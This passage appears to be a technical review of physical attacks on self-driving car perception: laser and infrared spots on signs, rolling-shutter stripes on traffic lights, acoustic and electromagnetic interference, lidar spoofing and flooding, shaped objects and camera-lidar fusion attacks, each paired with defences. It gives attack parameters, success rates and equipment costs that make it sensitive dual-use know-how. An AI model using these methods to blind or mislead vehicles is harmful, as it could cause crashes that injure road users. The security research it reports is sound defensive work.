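As a defence, the team trained a committee of networks. Each network checks one property of a detected object: its reflected light, surroundings, surface or apparent depth. The committee caught 99.4% of phantoms at a setting that gave no false alarms. It cut the phantoms' success rate against seven road-sign detectors from 81.2–99.7% to 0.01%.

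### Infrared spots on road signs

Camera sensors respond to some infrared light that people can't see. Most cameras have a filter to block it, but some carmakers leave the filter out to improve vision at night. Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser at road signs. An unfiltered camera records a grainy purple, magenta or orange spot on the sign, which looks ordinary to a driver. The network then misclassifies the sign or fails to detect it. Because the laser points at the sign, the attacker doesn't have to track a moving car.

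The team photographed such spots, simulated them on images of signs, and searched for the position, size and brightness that most reduced the network's confidence in the right answer. Indoors, with the camera three metres from the sign, the attack succeeded every time against all eight combinations of sign and network. Outdoors, they filmed from a car approaching from 12 metres away at up to 13 kilometres per hour, and the classifiers were wrong in 80.5% to 100% of frames.

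The outdoor rates apply to classifiers given an already cropped sign. Attacks on full detectors had mixed results. One attack on a stop sign, optimized for a camera six metres away, fooled YOLOv3 every time at six metres and never at four, five or seven. It fooled Faster R-CNN at all four distances. At 30 miles per hour, the car in Wang and colleagues' simulations would have had to start braking more than seven metres from the sign, before it reached the distances tested.

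Daylight weakens the attack, and Sato and colleagues had to halve the distance between laser and sign, from 3 metres at night to 1.5 in the daytime. They measured only 982 lux in the daytime test, roughly the light of an overcast day, whereas direct sunshine reaches tens of thousands. They expect that strong sunshine would require a laser in the most hazardous safety class, which they did not try. In a separate test on a speed limit sign, the laser worked from up to 25 metres away, but its success rate dropped to zero beyond that. No test combined that range with bright light.

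The attacker also had little control over which wrong sign the network reported. In the night-time drives, one speed limit classifier never output the label that the simulation had predicted. Later work tries to fix this. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success rates above 90% at almost all the camera positions tested, with some drops where the light source's reflection became prominent on the sign. Its driving tests start 30 metres from the sign and reach 30 kilometres per hour. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) criticizes earlier infrared attacks for relying on fixed patterns or continuous light, and often on high-power lasers. It instead uses a fast-spinning infrared display whose pattern the attacker can change or trigger at will.

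An infrared filter would stop the laser attack but would also remove the benefit of sensing infrared at night. Sato and colleagues therefore tested PatchCleanser, a defence with a mathematical guarantee against patches. It hides different parts of an image in turn and certifies a label if the network's predictions agree. In one test on simulated spots, it certified a wrong label for 54% of attacked images and 13% of clean ones. The test on attacked images was somewhat unfair, because the team had set PatchCleanser to expect a patch slightly smaller than the spot. The errors on clean images occurred because the guarantee itself assumes that an image remains recognizable with a part hidden, and on a speed limit sign that part may be a digit.

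Their own detector looks for the spot's unnatural colour and fine grain. By day, it detected 96% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean ones. At night, it detected 92% and raised false alarms on 6.7%, so a car could hardly act on a single image. Each test used only 75 clean and 75 attacked images, all from the camera the team had used to measure the colours.

### Coloured stripes from a rolling shutter

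Most cameras on vehicles have a rolling shutter, which exposes the sensor's rows of pixels one after another, so the bottom of the picture is captured slightly later than the top. A red laser that shines steadily into the lens tints the whole picture red, but a short flash tints only the rows that are collecting light at that moment. If a sensor works through 1,000 rows in a thirtieth of a second, a flash that lasts a twentieth of that time produces a red stripe about 50 rows tall, or somewhat taller because each row collects light for a while. If the flash repeats exactly once per frame, the stripe stays in the same place in the picture.

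In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) placed such stripes over traffic lights. A stripe that covers the whole light barely affects detection, but its colour can make the network report a green light as red or a red one as green. A stripe that covers only part of the light tends to break up its outline, which may cause the detector to miss it.

They tested two open-source recognition systems, one of them from Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. The table gives the success rates.

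| Test | Red reported as green | Green reported as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on photographs, best setting for each light | 18.2% | 34.4% |
| Real laser, average of five stationary cameras | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| Real laser, most vulnerable of the five | 30% | 86.25% |
| Real laser, aimed by hand at a moving car | 42.1% | 18% |

In the stationary tests, the team placed a half-size traffic light 5 to 15 metres from the camera, equivalent to a full-size one at 10 to 30 metres. In the moving test, a researcher at the roadside tracked the car through a telescope from 40 to 80 metres away as it drove at up to 20 kilometres per hour. The researcher kept the laser on the camera in 77 of 88 runs, but only 25 runs fooled the recognition system. When the team mounted the laser inside the car, which removed the need to aim, 23 of 27 runs succeeded. The two kinds of error also reverse order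 in the last row of the table, so the stationary tests are a poor guide to which mistake a moving car would make.

Timing also limits the attack. The attacker must know the camera's frame rate and can't tell where the stripe falls without seeing the camera's output. In the example above, a timing error of one part in a thousand moves the stripe by one row per frame, so it drifts past a traffic light 50 rows tall in under two seconds. Yan and colleagues suggest that a slowly drifting stripe may still cover the light for long enough. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), which also exploits the rolling shutter, adds that long exposures make the stripes less distinct.

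The team replayed their best results in a driving simulator to see how a car would respond. Apollo began to brake or move within half a second of a change in the reported colour, and in some runs it drove through a red light and hit other traffic. These runs show that a crash is possible, but not how likely it is. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 review classifies laser attacks on traffic lights as reliably causing errors in every frame, which is hard to reconcile with 25 successes in 88 roadside runs.

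An attacker who points the laser at the traffic light, where reflectors scatter the beam, does not need to track a car. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes one such attack and criticizes its developers for testing only whether networks classify the light correctly, and not detection.

Yan and colleagues propose two changes, either of which requires a redesigned shutter. Exposing the sensor's rows in random order would break the stripe into thin lines across the whole picture. Starting each frame from a random row would move the stripe around, so that it covered the traffic light only occasionally. They simulated the first change.

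### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Many cameras have an image stabilizer, which measures shaking with an inertial sensor and shifts the picture to cancel it. Certain sounds can make that sensor register movement. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used such sounds to make a stationary camera's stabilizer correct for motion that had not happened, which blurred the image. An object detector can then misclassify what is in the blurred image.

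The attack requires a camera with this kind of stabilizer. Zhang and colleagues rate its precision as medium, meaning the attacker can aim for a particular error but with considerable uncertainty. They expect it to affect driving only where the camera outweighs the other sensors. Their review also lists a hybrid attack, in which a printed patch causes a false detection only while sound is distorting the image. Such a patch could hang beside a road and affect only the vehicles the attacker chooses. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) studies acoustic attacks on several uses of computer vision.

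Electromagnetic attacks work because a camera's electronics can pick up radio energy, much as an aerial does. The interference alters the image signal after light has reached the sensor, so the scene looks normal to everyone present. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, found at the model level that the image can become noisy or lose part of the scene, causing detectors to give wrong results. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) covers one kind of image damage, and *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) covers ways to notice an attack in progress.

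### Optimized patterns and falsified signals

In *GhostImage* (2020), the attacker optimizes a pattern against the network, as in a classic adversarial example, and projects it into the camera lens. Success rates varied with the distance between projector and camera, reaching as high as 100%.

Sato and colleagues compared their optimized infrared laser spots with randomly placed ones. On stop signs, optimized spots always fooled all four networks, while random spots never fooled three of them and fooled the fourth 20% of the time. On speed limit signs, random spots fooled the four networks 10%, 60%, 64% and 100% of the time, so optimization added nothing against the last one. The same attack can thus behave like an adversarial example against one network and like plain interference against another.

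Yan and colleagues fall in between because they searched against a network, but only for a workable brightness and direction, not a pattern. They tried combinations of laser settings on simulated images and kept those that changed the reported colour. They chose this over the usual optimization because many combinations work (9.6% for the red laser and 22.6% for the green).

Phantoms involve no search. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which includes a test with false lane lines projected onto a track, argues that they exploit the model's intended function rather than a vulnerability in it. A phantom should transfer easily between networks because it relies on what they have all learned to recognize, and the high success rates against seven sign detectors are consistent with that. A more accurate pedestrian detector may be no safer, because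 it could also be better at detecting projected pedestrians.

Attacks that use sound are harder to classify. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a review, presents *Poltergeist* as an optimized attack that makes subtle changes to the camera's readings, while Ji and colleagues, who introduced the attack, describe a blurred image. Reviews also disagree about whether signal attacks count as adversarial. Electromagnetic noise that wipes out part of an image would mislead any vision software, including software with no neural network.

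## False laser returns and shaped objects against lidar

A lidar converts the travel time of each laser pulse into a distance:

$$d=\frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

Here c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and Δt is the time between firing and echo. If an echo arrives 100 nanoseconds late, the lidar places the object 15 metres too far away. An attacker who shines a laser pulse into the receiver at the right moment can therefore set the distance of a point. The attacker can only move points along the lidar's beams, because the lidar records each echo as coming from the direction its own laser was pointing.

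Injection attacks move enough lidar points to form the surface of a car that isn't there. Removal attacks move points away from a real car or pedestrian. These are the lidar versions of appearing and hiding attacks, respectively.

If an attacker stands 10 metres from a lidar, the lidar's pulse takes 33 nanoseconds to reach them and an instant reply takes another 33 to return, so the lidar records a point 10 metres away. A slower reply produces a point farther away. To create a nearer point, the attacker has to fire before the lidar's pulse arrives, and so must predict when the lidar will fire. Researchers call this synchronization, and it works on older lidars because they fire in a fixed rhythm.

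Many newer lidars have one of two features that disrupt an attacker's predictions of pulse timing. Timing randomization varies the interval between pulses. With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar appears to send pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and it rejects echoes whose gap doesn't match. Manufacturers added both features to prevent interference between neighbouring lidars rather than to block attacks.

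### The first optimized injection

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Baidu's Apollo software detect an obstacle about five metres ahead of the car. They used a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar with 16 lasers. They first injected simple patterns, such as a wall, but Apollo reported no obstacle.

Their equipment could affect only 8 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view. At five metres, that covers about 70 centimetres, less than half the width of a car. They therefore optimized the few points they could inject as a perturbation against the network, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of it.

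Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid and calculates eight features for each cell, such as the number of points and their greatest height. The network then estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle, and later steps group the likely cells into objects. The team built an objective from those later steps and searched for shifts of the injected pattern that satisfied it. Ordinary optimization succeeded only 30% of the time because it got stuck on poor solutions. Starting the search from many sampled positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car from setting off.

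*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports the next advance, an attack that needs no access to the network and creates up to 200 stable false points on the same lidar. The points are arranged like those from a distant or half-hidden car. Real cars in those positions return few points, so a detector has to accept sparse patterns. The attack exploits this by placing such a pattern close to the vehicle.

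### Removing real points

In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) showed how to delete an object's points before they reach the network. By default, the lidars they studied keep only the strongest echo from each pulse, and the software discards points implausibly close to the sensor. For the VLP-16, the cut-off is 40 centimetres in one common driver and 90 centimetres in Apollo. The attacker sends a strong false echo that would place a point inside that limit, so the lidar keeps the false echo instead of the real one and the software discards the resulting point.

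The attack covered 45 degrees of the lidar's view, enough to clear a gap 7.7 metres wide at 10 metres. It required less precision than injection because any position below the cut-off would work. With the lidar on a vehicle moving at 5 kilometres per hour, the team removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

That may not be enough to hide a pedestrian. In later road tests, a detector usually missed a pedestrian only when at least 95% of the lidar points were missing.

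In *PLA-LiDAR*, Jin and colleagues (2023) both injected false points and removed real ones. They injected about 4,200 false points and tested two lidars, whereas earlier teams had each tested one. They aimed the laser by hand at a car driving alongside, up to 15 metres away, so the target hardly moved relative to the attacker.

### Old and new lidars compared

Almost all of this evidence came from the VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) extended the evidence to nine lidars, three older and six newer. They also used a flooding attack that needs no synchronization with the lidar. The attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does, so a false echo reaches the receiver at a random moment during every measurement. Each real point jumps to a random distance or disappears. The table gives results for the seven lidars on which they counted points.

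| Lidar | Feature that affects spoofing | False points injected | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | About 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing, unusual wavelength | 28 | 28 |
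| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

On the five newer lidars, the injected points landed at random and formed no chosen shape. The team had no laser at the right wavelength for the OS1-32, so that result shows little about timing randomization. Most of the false points on the L515 probably fell outside its nine-metre range and vanished, which would explain why so many real points disappeared and so few false ones appeared.

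Several assumptions behind the earlier attacks failed:

- Attackers no longer needed to exploit a weakness in the network. A nearby car takes about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, and with better equipment the team injected more than 6,000 across 80 degrees.
- Earlier papers assumed that an attacker could inject any chosen pattern. Only the VLP-16 allowed this. On the VLP-32c, a false pulse always produced two points at the same distance.
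- Removal by very close points failed on every newer lidar because it requires synchronization. The XT32 also has no minimum distance.
- Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues had found the attack weaker outdoors and in daylight. The new team saw no such drop and suspected poor focusing in the earlier equipment.

Even on the VLP-16, control over the false points was imperfect. Points within one scan missed their intended distance by about 10 centimetres, which corresponds to a timing error of less than a nanosecond, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans.

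### How much the newer features help

The team then simulated injected cars with errors based on these measurements. The attack fooled five detectors 80% to 100% of the time without timing randomization, but its average success rate against each detector fell to between 16% and 34% when randomization was used.

The training data mattered even more than the design of the network. The team tested five pretrained versions of one detector, PointPillars, each trained on a different dataset. Averaged over the same levels of randomization, injection succeeded 10% of the time against the version from Apollo and 100% against the version trained on the nuScenes dataset. The nuScenes version reported a car from as few as 10 points, which made it easy to fool by adding false points but harder to fool by removing real ones. The Apollo version had the opposite weakness, so making the detector more or less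 sensitive can't fix both problems.

The distance errors listed for the simulation behind these rates appear to be twice what the team's own formula gives. On the Helios, for example, the firing interval varied by about 5 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 0.75 metres, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The real protection may therefore be weaker than in the simulation.

The team also counted an injection as successful if any detected box overlapped the false car's position. Against PointPillars trained on the KITTI dataset, the success rate was 2% with the Helios's small timing variation and 60% with the very large variation of another lidar, the Leddar Pixell. Points scattered across at least a hundred metres probably produced some boxes in the right place by chance. This result fits poorly with the team's advice to make the randomization as large as possible.

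Fingerprinting reduced the success of simulated injection attacks by only 3% on average. The team simulated fingerprinting by keeping 100 points from the false car. On the real XT32, only 2.1% of false points got through, which would leave about 42 points of a 2,000-point car, so the simulation may understate how well fingerprinting protects.

Fingerprinting worked much better against removal. In simulations, a car drove at 40 kilometres per hour towards another vehicle, with ten runs for each setting. With the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios, the car crashed in every run if flooding began at least 18 metres from the obstacle, but in at most one run in ten if it began at 10 metres. With the XT32, the car never crashed at any distance tested, although the attack hid the obstacle from one detector in up to 32% of trials. As with stop signs, a hiding attack has to begin early and keep working.

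These attacks are also hard to classify as white-box or black-box. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* calls its attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the network, but Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues classify the same attack as white-box because the attacker must know the lidar's firing pattern.

### Tests at driving speed

Much of the same team then tried to attack a car at ordinary road speeds. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) placed their equipment beside a private road, with a pedestrian standing 10 metres from the equipment and two metres from the lane. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards the equipment and pedestrian at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The equipment detected the infrared light emitted by the lidar and used it to track the lidar from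 about 110 metres away. The earlier method, which recognized the lidar in ordinary camera images, had failed at 10 metres.

They also developed a flooding attack for lidars with fingerprinting, the protection that had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study. If false pulses are dense enough, some match the expected gap by chance, but firing so densely overheats the attacker's laser. The new attack floods the lidar only while it is scanning the target object, so the laser can cool in between. The attacker needs to know roughly when this scan happens, but not the lidar's exact firing times. In stationary tests, the attack removed 96% of points on the XT32 and all of them on the Hesai AT128, whereas ordinary flooding removed at most about 20%. Outdoors, it hid a car 12 metres from the XT32 with a 98% success rate for 15 seconds.

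The table compares attack success at 60 kilometres per hour with how often the detector missed the pedestrian without any attack. The Horizon lidar uses random timing, and the AT128 uses fingerprinting.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
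| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon results, the attack succeeded 96% of the time at about 28 metres, which is where a vehicle would have to detect the pedestrian to stop in time. The team puts the braking distance at 20 metres, excluding reaction time, and a vehicle that takes half a second to react travels another 8 metres. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack.

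The AT128 results are much harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 metres, the 50% success rate is not evidence of an effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack. The team attributes the lower success rate at close range to its own receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light, but the detector's poor performance matters at least as much. Beyond 40 metres, the attack clearly worked.

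Injection required the older VLP-32c, whose laser firing is predictable. With the car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the team injected a false wall that averaged 1,016 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it and 410 points within the last 10 metres. Zhang and colleagues judge that placing a false object within five metres is still difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors, and the results of this test do not contradict that.

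Because of the limits of its test site, the team tested a car under software control only at low speed. The car had a VLP-32c lidar and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped seven metres before an inflatable car, but under a removal attack it hit the inflatable car at 5 kilometres per hour. In a separate test at 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there while the attack lasted.

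Autoware's detector in these tests simply grouped nearby points into objects, so the attacks worked without a neural network to fool.

### Electromagnetic interference

An attacker can disturb a lidar with radio-frequency interference, without sending any light into its receiver. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) traces the effect to three parts of the device: the circuit that receives the laser echoes, the sensors that monitor the lidar's condition, and the mechanism that steers the beam. These parts can pick up interference even in products that have passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests. Randomizing the laser's timing might not protect the monitoring sensors or the steering, because neither depends on when an echo arrives.

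### Shaping an object to fool the detector

An attacker can also change the point cloud with an ordinary solid object. The lidar measures the object correctly, but its shape makes the network give a wrong output.

Researchers represent the object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles whose corners they can move. They simulate a lidar scan by tracing each laser beam until it hits a triangle. For a lidar at position o and a beam in direction r, the distance to the surface is

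$$s=\frac{n\cdot(v-o)}{n\cdot r}$$

where v is a corner of the triangle and n is the direction the triangle faces. The formula shows how each point moves when the attacker reshapes the mesh. Suppose a beam travels along the x-axis and hits a slanted surface with n = (0.8, 0.6). Sliding the surface 10 centimetres sideways, along the y-axis, changes the measured distance by 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.075 metres, or 7.5 centimetres.

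The attacker adds the simulated points to a scene, runs the detector and calculates which movements of the corners would most reduce its confidence. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on lidar, write the general objective as

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{per}}$$

where L_adv measures how far the detector is from the attacker's goal, L_per penalizes large changes to the points, and λ sets the balance between them. For a mesh, the attacker can use the second term to penalize jagged shapes that would be hard to build.

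The gradient doesn't account for the sudden change in a point's position when a beam misses the edge of the object and hits whatever lies behind it. The scan is also sparse. The VLP-16's beams are two degrees apart vertically, or 35 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, so an object half a metre tall may return only one or two rows of points. A small change in distance moves those rows to different parts of the object, so the attacker has to optimize over many positions, as with a printed patch.

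Tu and colleagues (2020) used this approach to design an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the car from another vehicle's lidar detector. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, reports a success rate of 80% for the attack. The scan still contains most of the car's own points, so the attack exploits the network's response to an unusual shape. A laser removal attack instead keeps points from reaching the network, so better training can't recover them.

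Shaped objects can also create false detections. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Roadside Physical Adversarial Attack Against Deep Learning in Lidar Perception Modules*, describe roadside objects designed so that a detector mistakes them for cars. Other researchers have shaped a traffic cone to evade camera and lidar detection at the same time.

Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, write that lidar point clouds are less susceptible to adversarial attacks than images. This is plausible for shaped objects, because the attacker controls only a few points and cannot choose their directions. The claim is unreliable for laser attacks, which can replace thousands of points at once.

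### Mirrors and other reflective surfaces

A mirror can mislead a lidar without any optimization. Most surfaces scatter some laser light back to the sensor, but a tilted mirror reflects almost all the light elsewhere. Kim and Kaur explain that the lidar treats a space as empty if no light returns from it.

If the redirected beam hits another object, some of its light can return by the same route. Suppose a mirror is 10 metres from the lidar and reflects the beam onto a wall six metres from the mirror. The light travels 16 metres each way, so the lidar misses the mirror and records part of the wall as a point six metres directly behind it.

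This false wall stays in place as the car moves, as a real one would, but the lidar can detect it only through the mirror's outline. The effect therefore depends on the mirror's size and angle, the car's path and the objects nearby. Guesmi and Shafique treat reflective objects as a separate class from shaped ones, which makes sense because a mirror distorts the distance measurement itself.

### What each attack requires

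*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (2022) points out that lasers, specially shaped objects and carefully placed objects can all produce the same false points. An effect shown with one method may therefore be possible with another, though the practical requirements differ a great deal.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker needs at the scene |
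|---|---|---|
| Injecting a chosen pattern | The lidar's firing pattern, and the network if few points are available | A laser that stays on the lidar |
| Removal by very close points | The firing pattern and the software's minimum distance | A laser that stays on the lidar |
| Removal by flooding | Little about the lidar's timing, or its approximate scan timing if it has fingerprinting | A laser that stays on the lidar |
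| Shaped object | The target network or a good surrogate | An accurately built object in the right place |
| Mirror | The layout of the scene | A reflective surface at the right angle |

Laser attacks can target one car and stop without leaving anything behind. The equipment for the road tests cost about $2,300, plus more than $11,000 for laboratory instruments and a laptop. It could aim only at a lidar of known height on a flat, straight road. A shaped object needs no aiming or power and affects every passing vehicle that uses a similar detector, but it stays in view as evidence. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues add that building such objects takes extreme accuracy.

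### Defences

Of the protections inside the lidar, timing randomization has the fewest drawbacks because it doesn't reduce range or endanger eyes. It prevents an attacker from drawing a chosen shape, but flooding still works. Stronger fingerprinting would help against flooding, but safety limits on laser power make this difficult. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that dividing the same power among N pulses reduces a lidar's range by a factor of √N, so a lidar that could reach 120 metres with one pulse would reach only 60 with four.

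Some software defences against injected laser returns assume that an attacker can't fake a complete, realistic car. Results on the VLP-16, an old lidar, disprove that assumption for that device, but it is still hard to inject a chosen shape into newer lidars.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two detectors of their own against removal attacks. One looks for suspicious shadows, the empty regions that normally lie behind solid objects. It caught 91.2% of attacks but raised false alarms in 17.5% of normal cases. If each scan counts as a case, a lidar that scans ten times a second would raise almost two a second. The other detector, which examines the points' horizontal directions, caught every attack and raised false alarms in only 0.02% of normal cases. Both were tested on removal by very close points, so these rates may not apply to flooding, which leaves random points behind.

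Flooding should be easy to notice for that reason. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest measuring the randomness of the point cloud and slowing the car when that randomness looks abnormal. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extends the road experiments to detection.

Recovering the real scene during an attack is harder than detecting the attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that false points look just like real ones once the lidar has reduced each measurement to a distance, and that existing protections can still leave pedestrians undetected. It proposes rebuilding the scene from the full waveform, the complete record of light reaching the receiver. This record may still contain a weaker genuine echo even if the lidar would normally report only the attacker's pulse.

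Other work from 2026 concerns a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many robots and some cars match successive lidar scans to work out how far they have moved, and false points can distort the match. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in streets and buildings, where plenty of real features keep the match accurate. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcomes this by coordinating the shape and movement of the false points. The paper also presents a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of movement with one from inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect. Nagata, Koide and colleagues report that the defence detects the attack accurately and reduces the resulting position error. It would not reveal a false pedestrian that leaves the movement estimate unchanged.

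## Attacks on sensor fusion, processing speed and training data

A car that combines a camera with a lidar should resist most of the attacks described so far, because the fusion software can in principle use a sensor that is still right to correct the other. A sticker leaves a lidar's distance measurements unchanged, and a laser fired into a lidar does not add a car to the camera image. However, researchers have fooled both sensors with one object and exploited the rule that matches their detections. Others have attacked the time the software takes to process a frame or the network's training data, which an extra sensor does not protect.

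### One object against two sensors

An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this to design a traffic cone that neither sensor's network detects. They moved the corners of an ordinary cone's digital mesh but kept the cone's colour, so it just looks worn.

Their targets run separate camera and lidar networks and merge the results by fixed rules, which is a form of late fusion. For such systems, the objective amounts to

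$$\min_{S^a}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[c_{\text{cam}}(t(S^a))+c_{\text{lidar}}(t(S^a))+\lambda L_r(S^a,S)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta(S^a,S)\le\varepsilon$$

Here S is the original cone, Sᵃ is the altered one, and t turns and shifts it at random. The two c terms are the networks' confidence that an object is there. L_r penalizes rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Δ is the furthest that any corner moves along any axis, and its limit, ε, was usually 2 centimetres. The attacker doesn't need to model the fusion rule, because if both networks miss the cone there is nothing to merge.

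At each step, the attacker renders the cone into a camera image and a lidar scan, using the sensors' measured positions so that both show it in the same place. Lidar posed a further problem because many lidar networks use features such as the number of points in each grid cell, which changes only when a point crosses a cell boundary. In a cell one metre wide, moving a point from 10 to 20 centimetres off centre changes nothing, while moving it from 49 to 51 centimetres removes it from the count. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the team replaced the jump in the count with a steep but smooth curve.

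They tested the cone digitally in 100 road scenes from the KITTI dataset, 7 metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the cone, which happened in all 100 scenes. Random dents of a similar size worked in 8% of scenes, and a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, worked in 9%. A child's toy car was harder to hide, probably because the networks had been trained on many cars, but the attack still succeeded in 91% to 97% of scenes.

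In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software at 30 kilometres per hour hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary cone in none. The tracker had made the stop-sign attacks fail in simulation, but here it never received a detection because both networks missed the cone in every frame.

The physical evidence is thinner. The team lost access to its lidar-equipped car early in the project. Before that, it had tested a full-size cube instead of the cone, and only against lidar. The detector found the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. To test both sensors, the team printed the cone at less than a sixth of its size and placed it on a paper road. Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions, but the positions correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres from a real car. A car at 25 miles per hour could no longer stop at that distance, so the test doesn't show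 that a printed cone stays hidden early enough for detection to matter.

The attacker also needs full knowledge of the networks, although toy cars designed for one pair fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. The team did not test systems that use a neural network for fusion.

### False points in line with a real car

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked only the lidar. They first simulated ordinary injected points and found that fusion defended well against them. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion networks. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

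They then exploited the fact that a single camera cannot measure distance. An object could lie anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the camera and passes through the edges of the box drawn around it in the image. In a frustum attack, named after the geometric term for a slice of such a pyramid, the attacker puts false lidar points nearer or farther than a real car but in the same line of sight, so they agree with the camera image. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but nothing about the networks.

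This works because of the matching rule for late fusion. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall is 25 metres away, and the camera's box around it measures 72 by 60 pixels. The threshold for intersection over union is 0.5.

| Position of the false car | Projected lidar box | Intersection over union | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m behind the real car, same line of sight | 56 × 47 pixels | 0.61 | Accepted |
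| 7 m behind, 3 m to the side | 56 × 47 pixels | 0 | Rejected |
| 15 m behind, same line of sight | 45 × 38 pixels | 0.39 | Rejected |

When the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the ratio is the ratio of their areas. If the false car is d metres from the camera, this is (25/d)² when it is behind the real car and (d/25)² when it is in front. The attacker can therefore put the false car anywhere between about 18 and 35 metres away. A threshold of 0.7 would narrow the range to 21 to 30 metres, but it would also reject more genuine pairs whose boxes are slightly off.

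The real car still produces its own lidar box, which also matches the camera box, so this rule would report two cars. Some fusion networks allow only one object per camera box and must choose between the two. In one example from Hallyburton and colleagues, 20 false points scattered randomly 7 metres behind a car with 238 genuine points made such a network report the car at the false position and miss the real one.

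The team ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven detection systems, three of them lidar-only. Nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away was vulnerable, meaning that at least one combination of point count and distance produced a false object. This measure favours the attacker, who would not know in advance which combination works. Still, the smallest successful attack usually needed fewer than 20 points on average, and a random cluster of points worked about as well as a copy of a car's outline.

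A false object must also persist long enough to affect driving. In one simulated sequence, the team injected ten clusters over two seconds, each closer than the last. The tracker accepted eight and predicted a collision about a second later. In another sequence, five clusters in one second made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to close the gap. An eighth system, Apollo, made an emergency stop for a false object in front of a real car. For that test, the team altered recorded sensor data and replayed the resulting commands in a simulator.

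In a frustum attack with real equipment, researchers moved a cluster of false points back and forth behind a target car, but the lidar under attack was stationary. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later kept a laser on a lidar moving at 60 kilometres per hour in road tests, so aiming has become less of an obstacle. Timing randomization in newer lidars probably protects better than the difficulty of aiming, because a frustum attack depends on choosing how far away the false points appear.

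### The simulated phantom pedestrian

In their 2026 review, Khan and colleagues proposed an attack that sends separate signals to the camera and the lidar. An infrared laser creates a pedestrian-like pattern in the camera image while false lidar points form a pedestrian in the same place. The attacker must know roughly how the two sensors are aligned and must synchronize the signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds.

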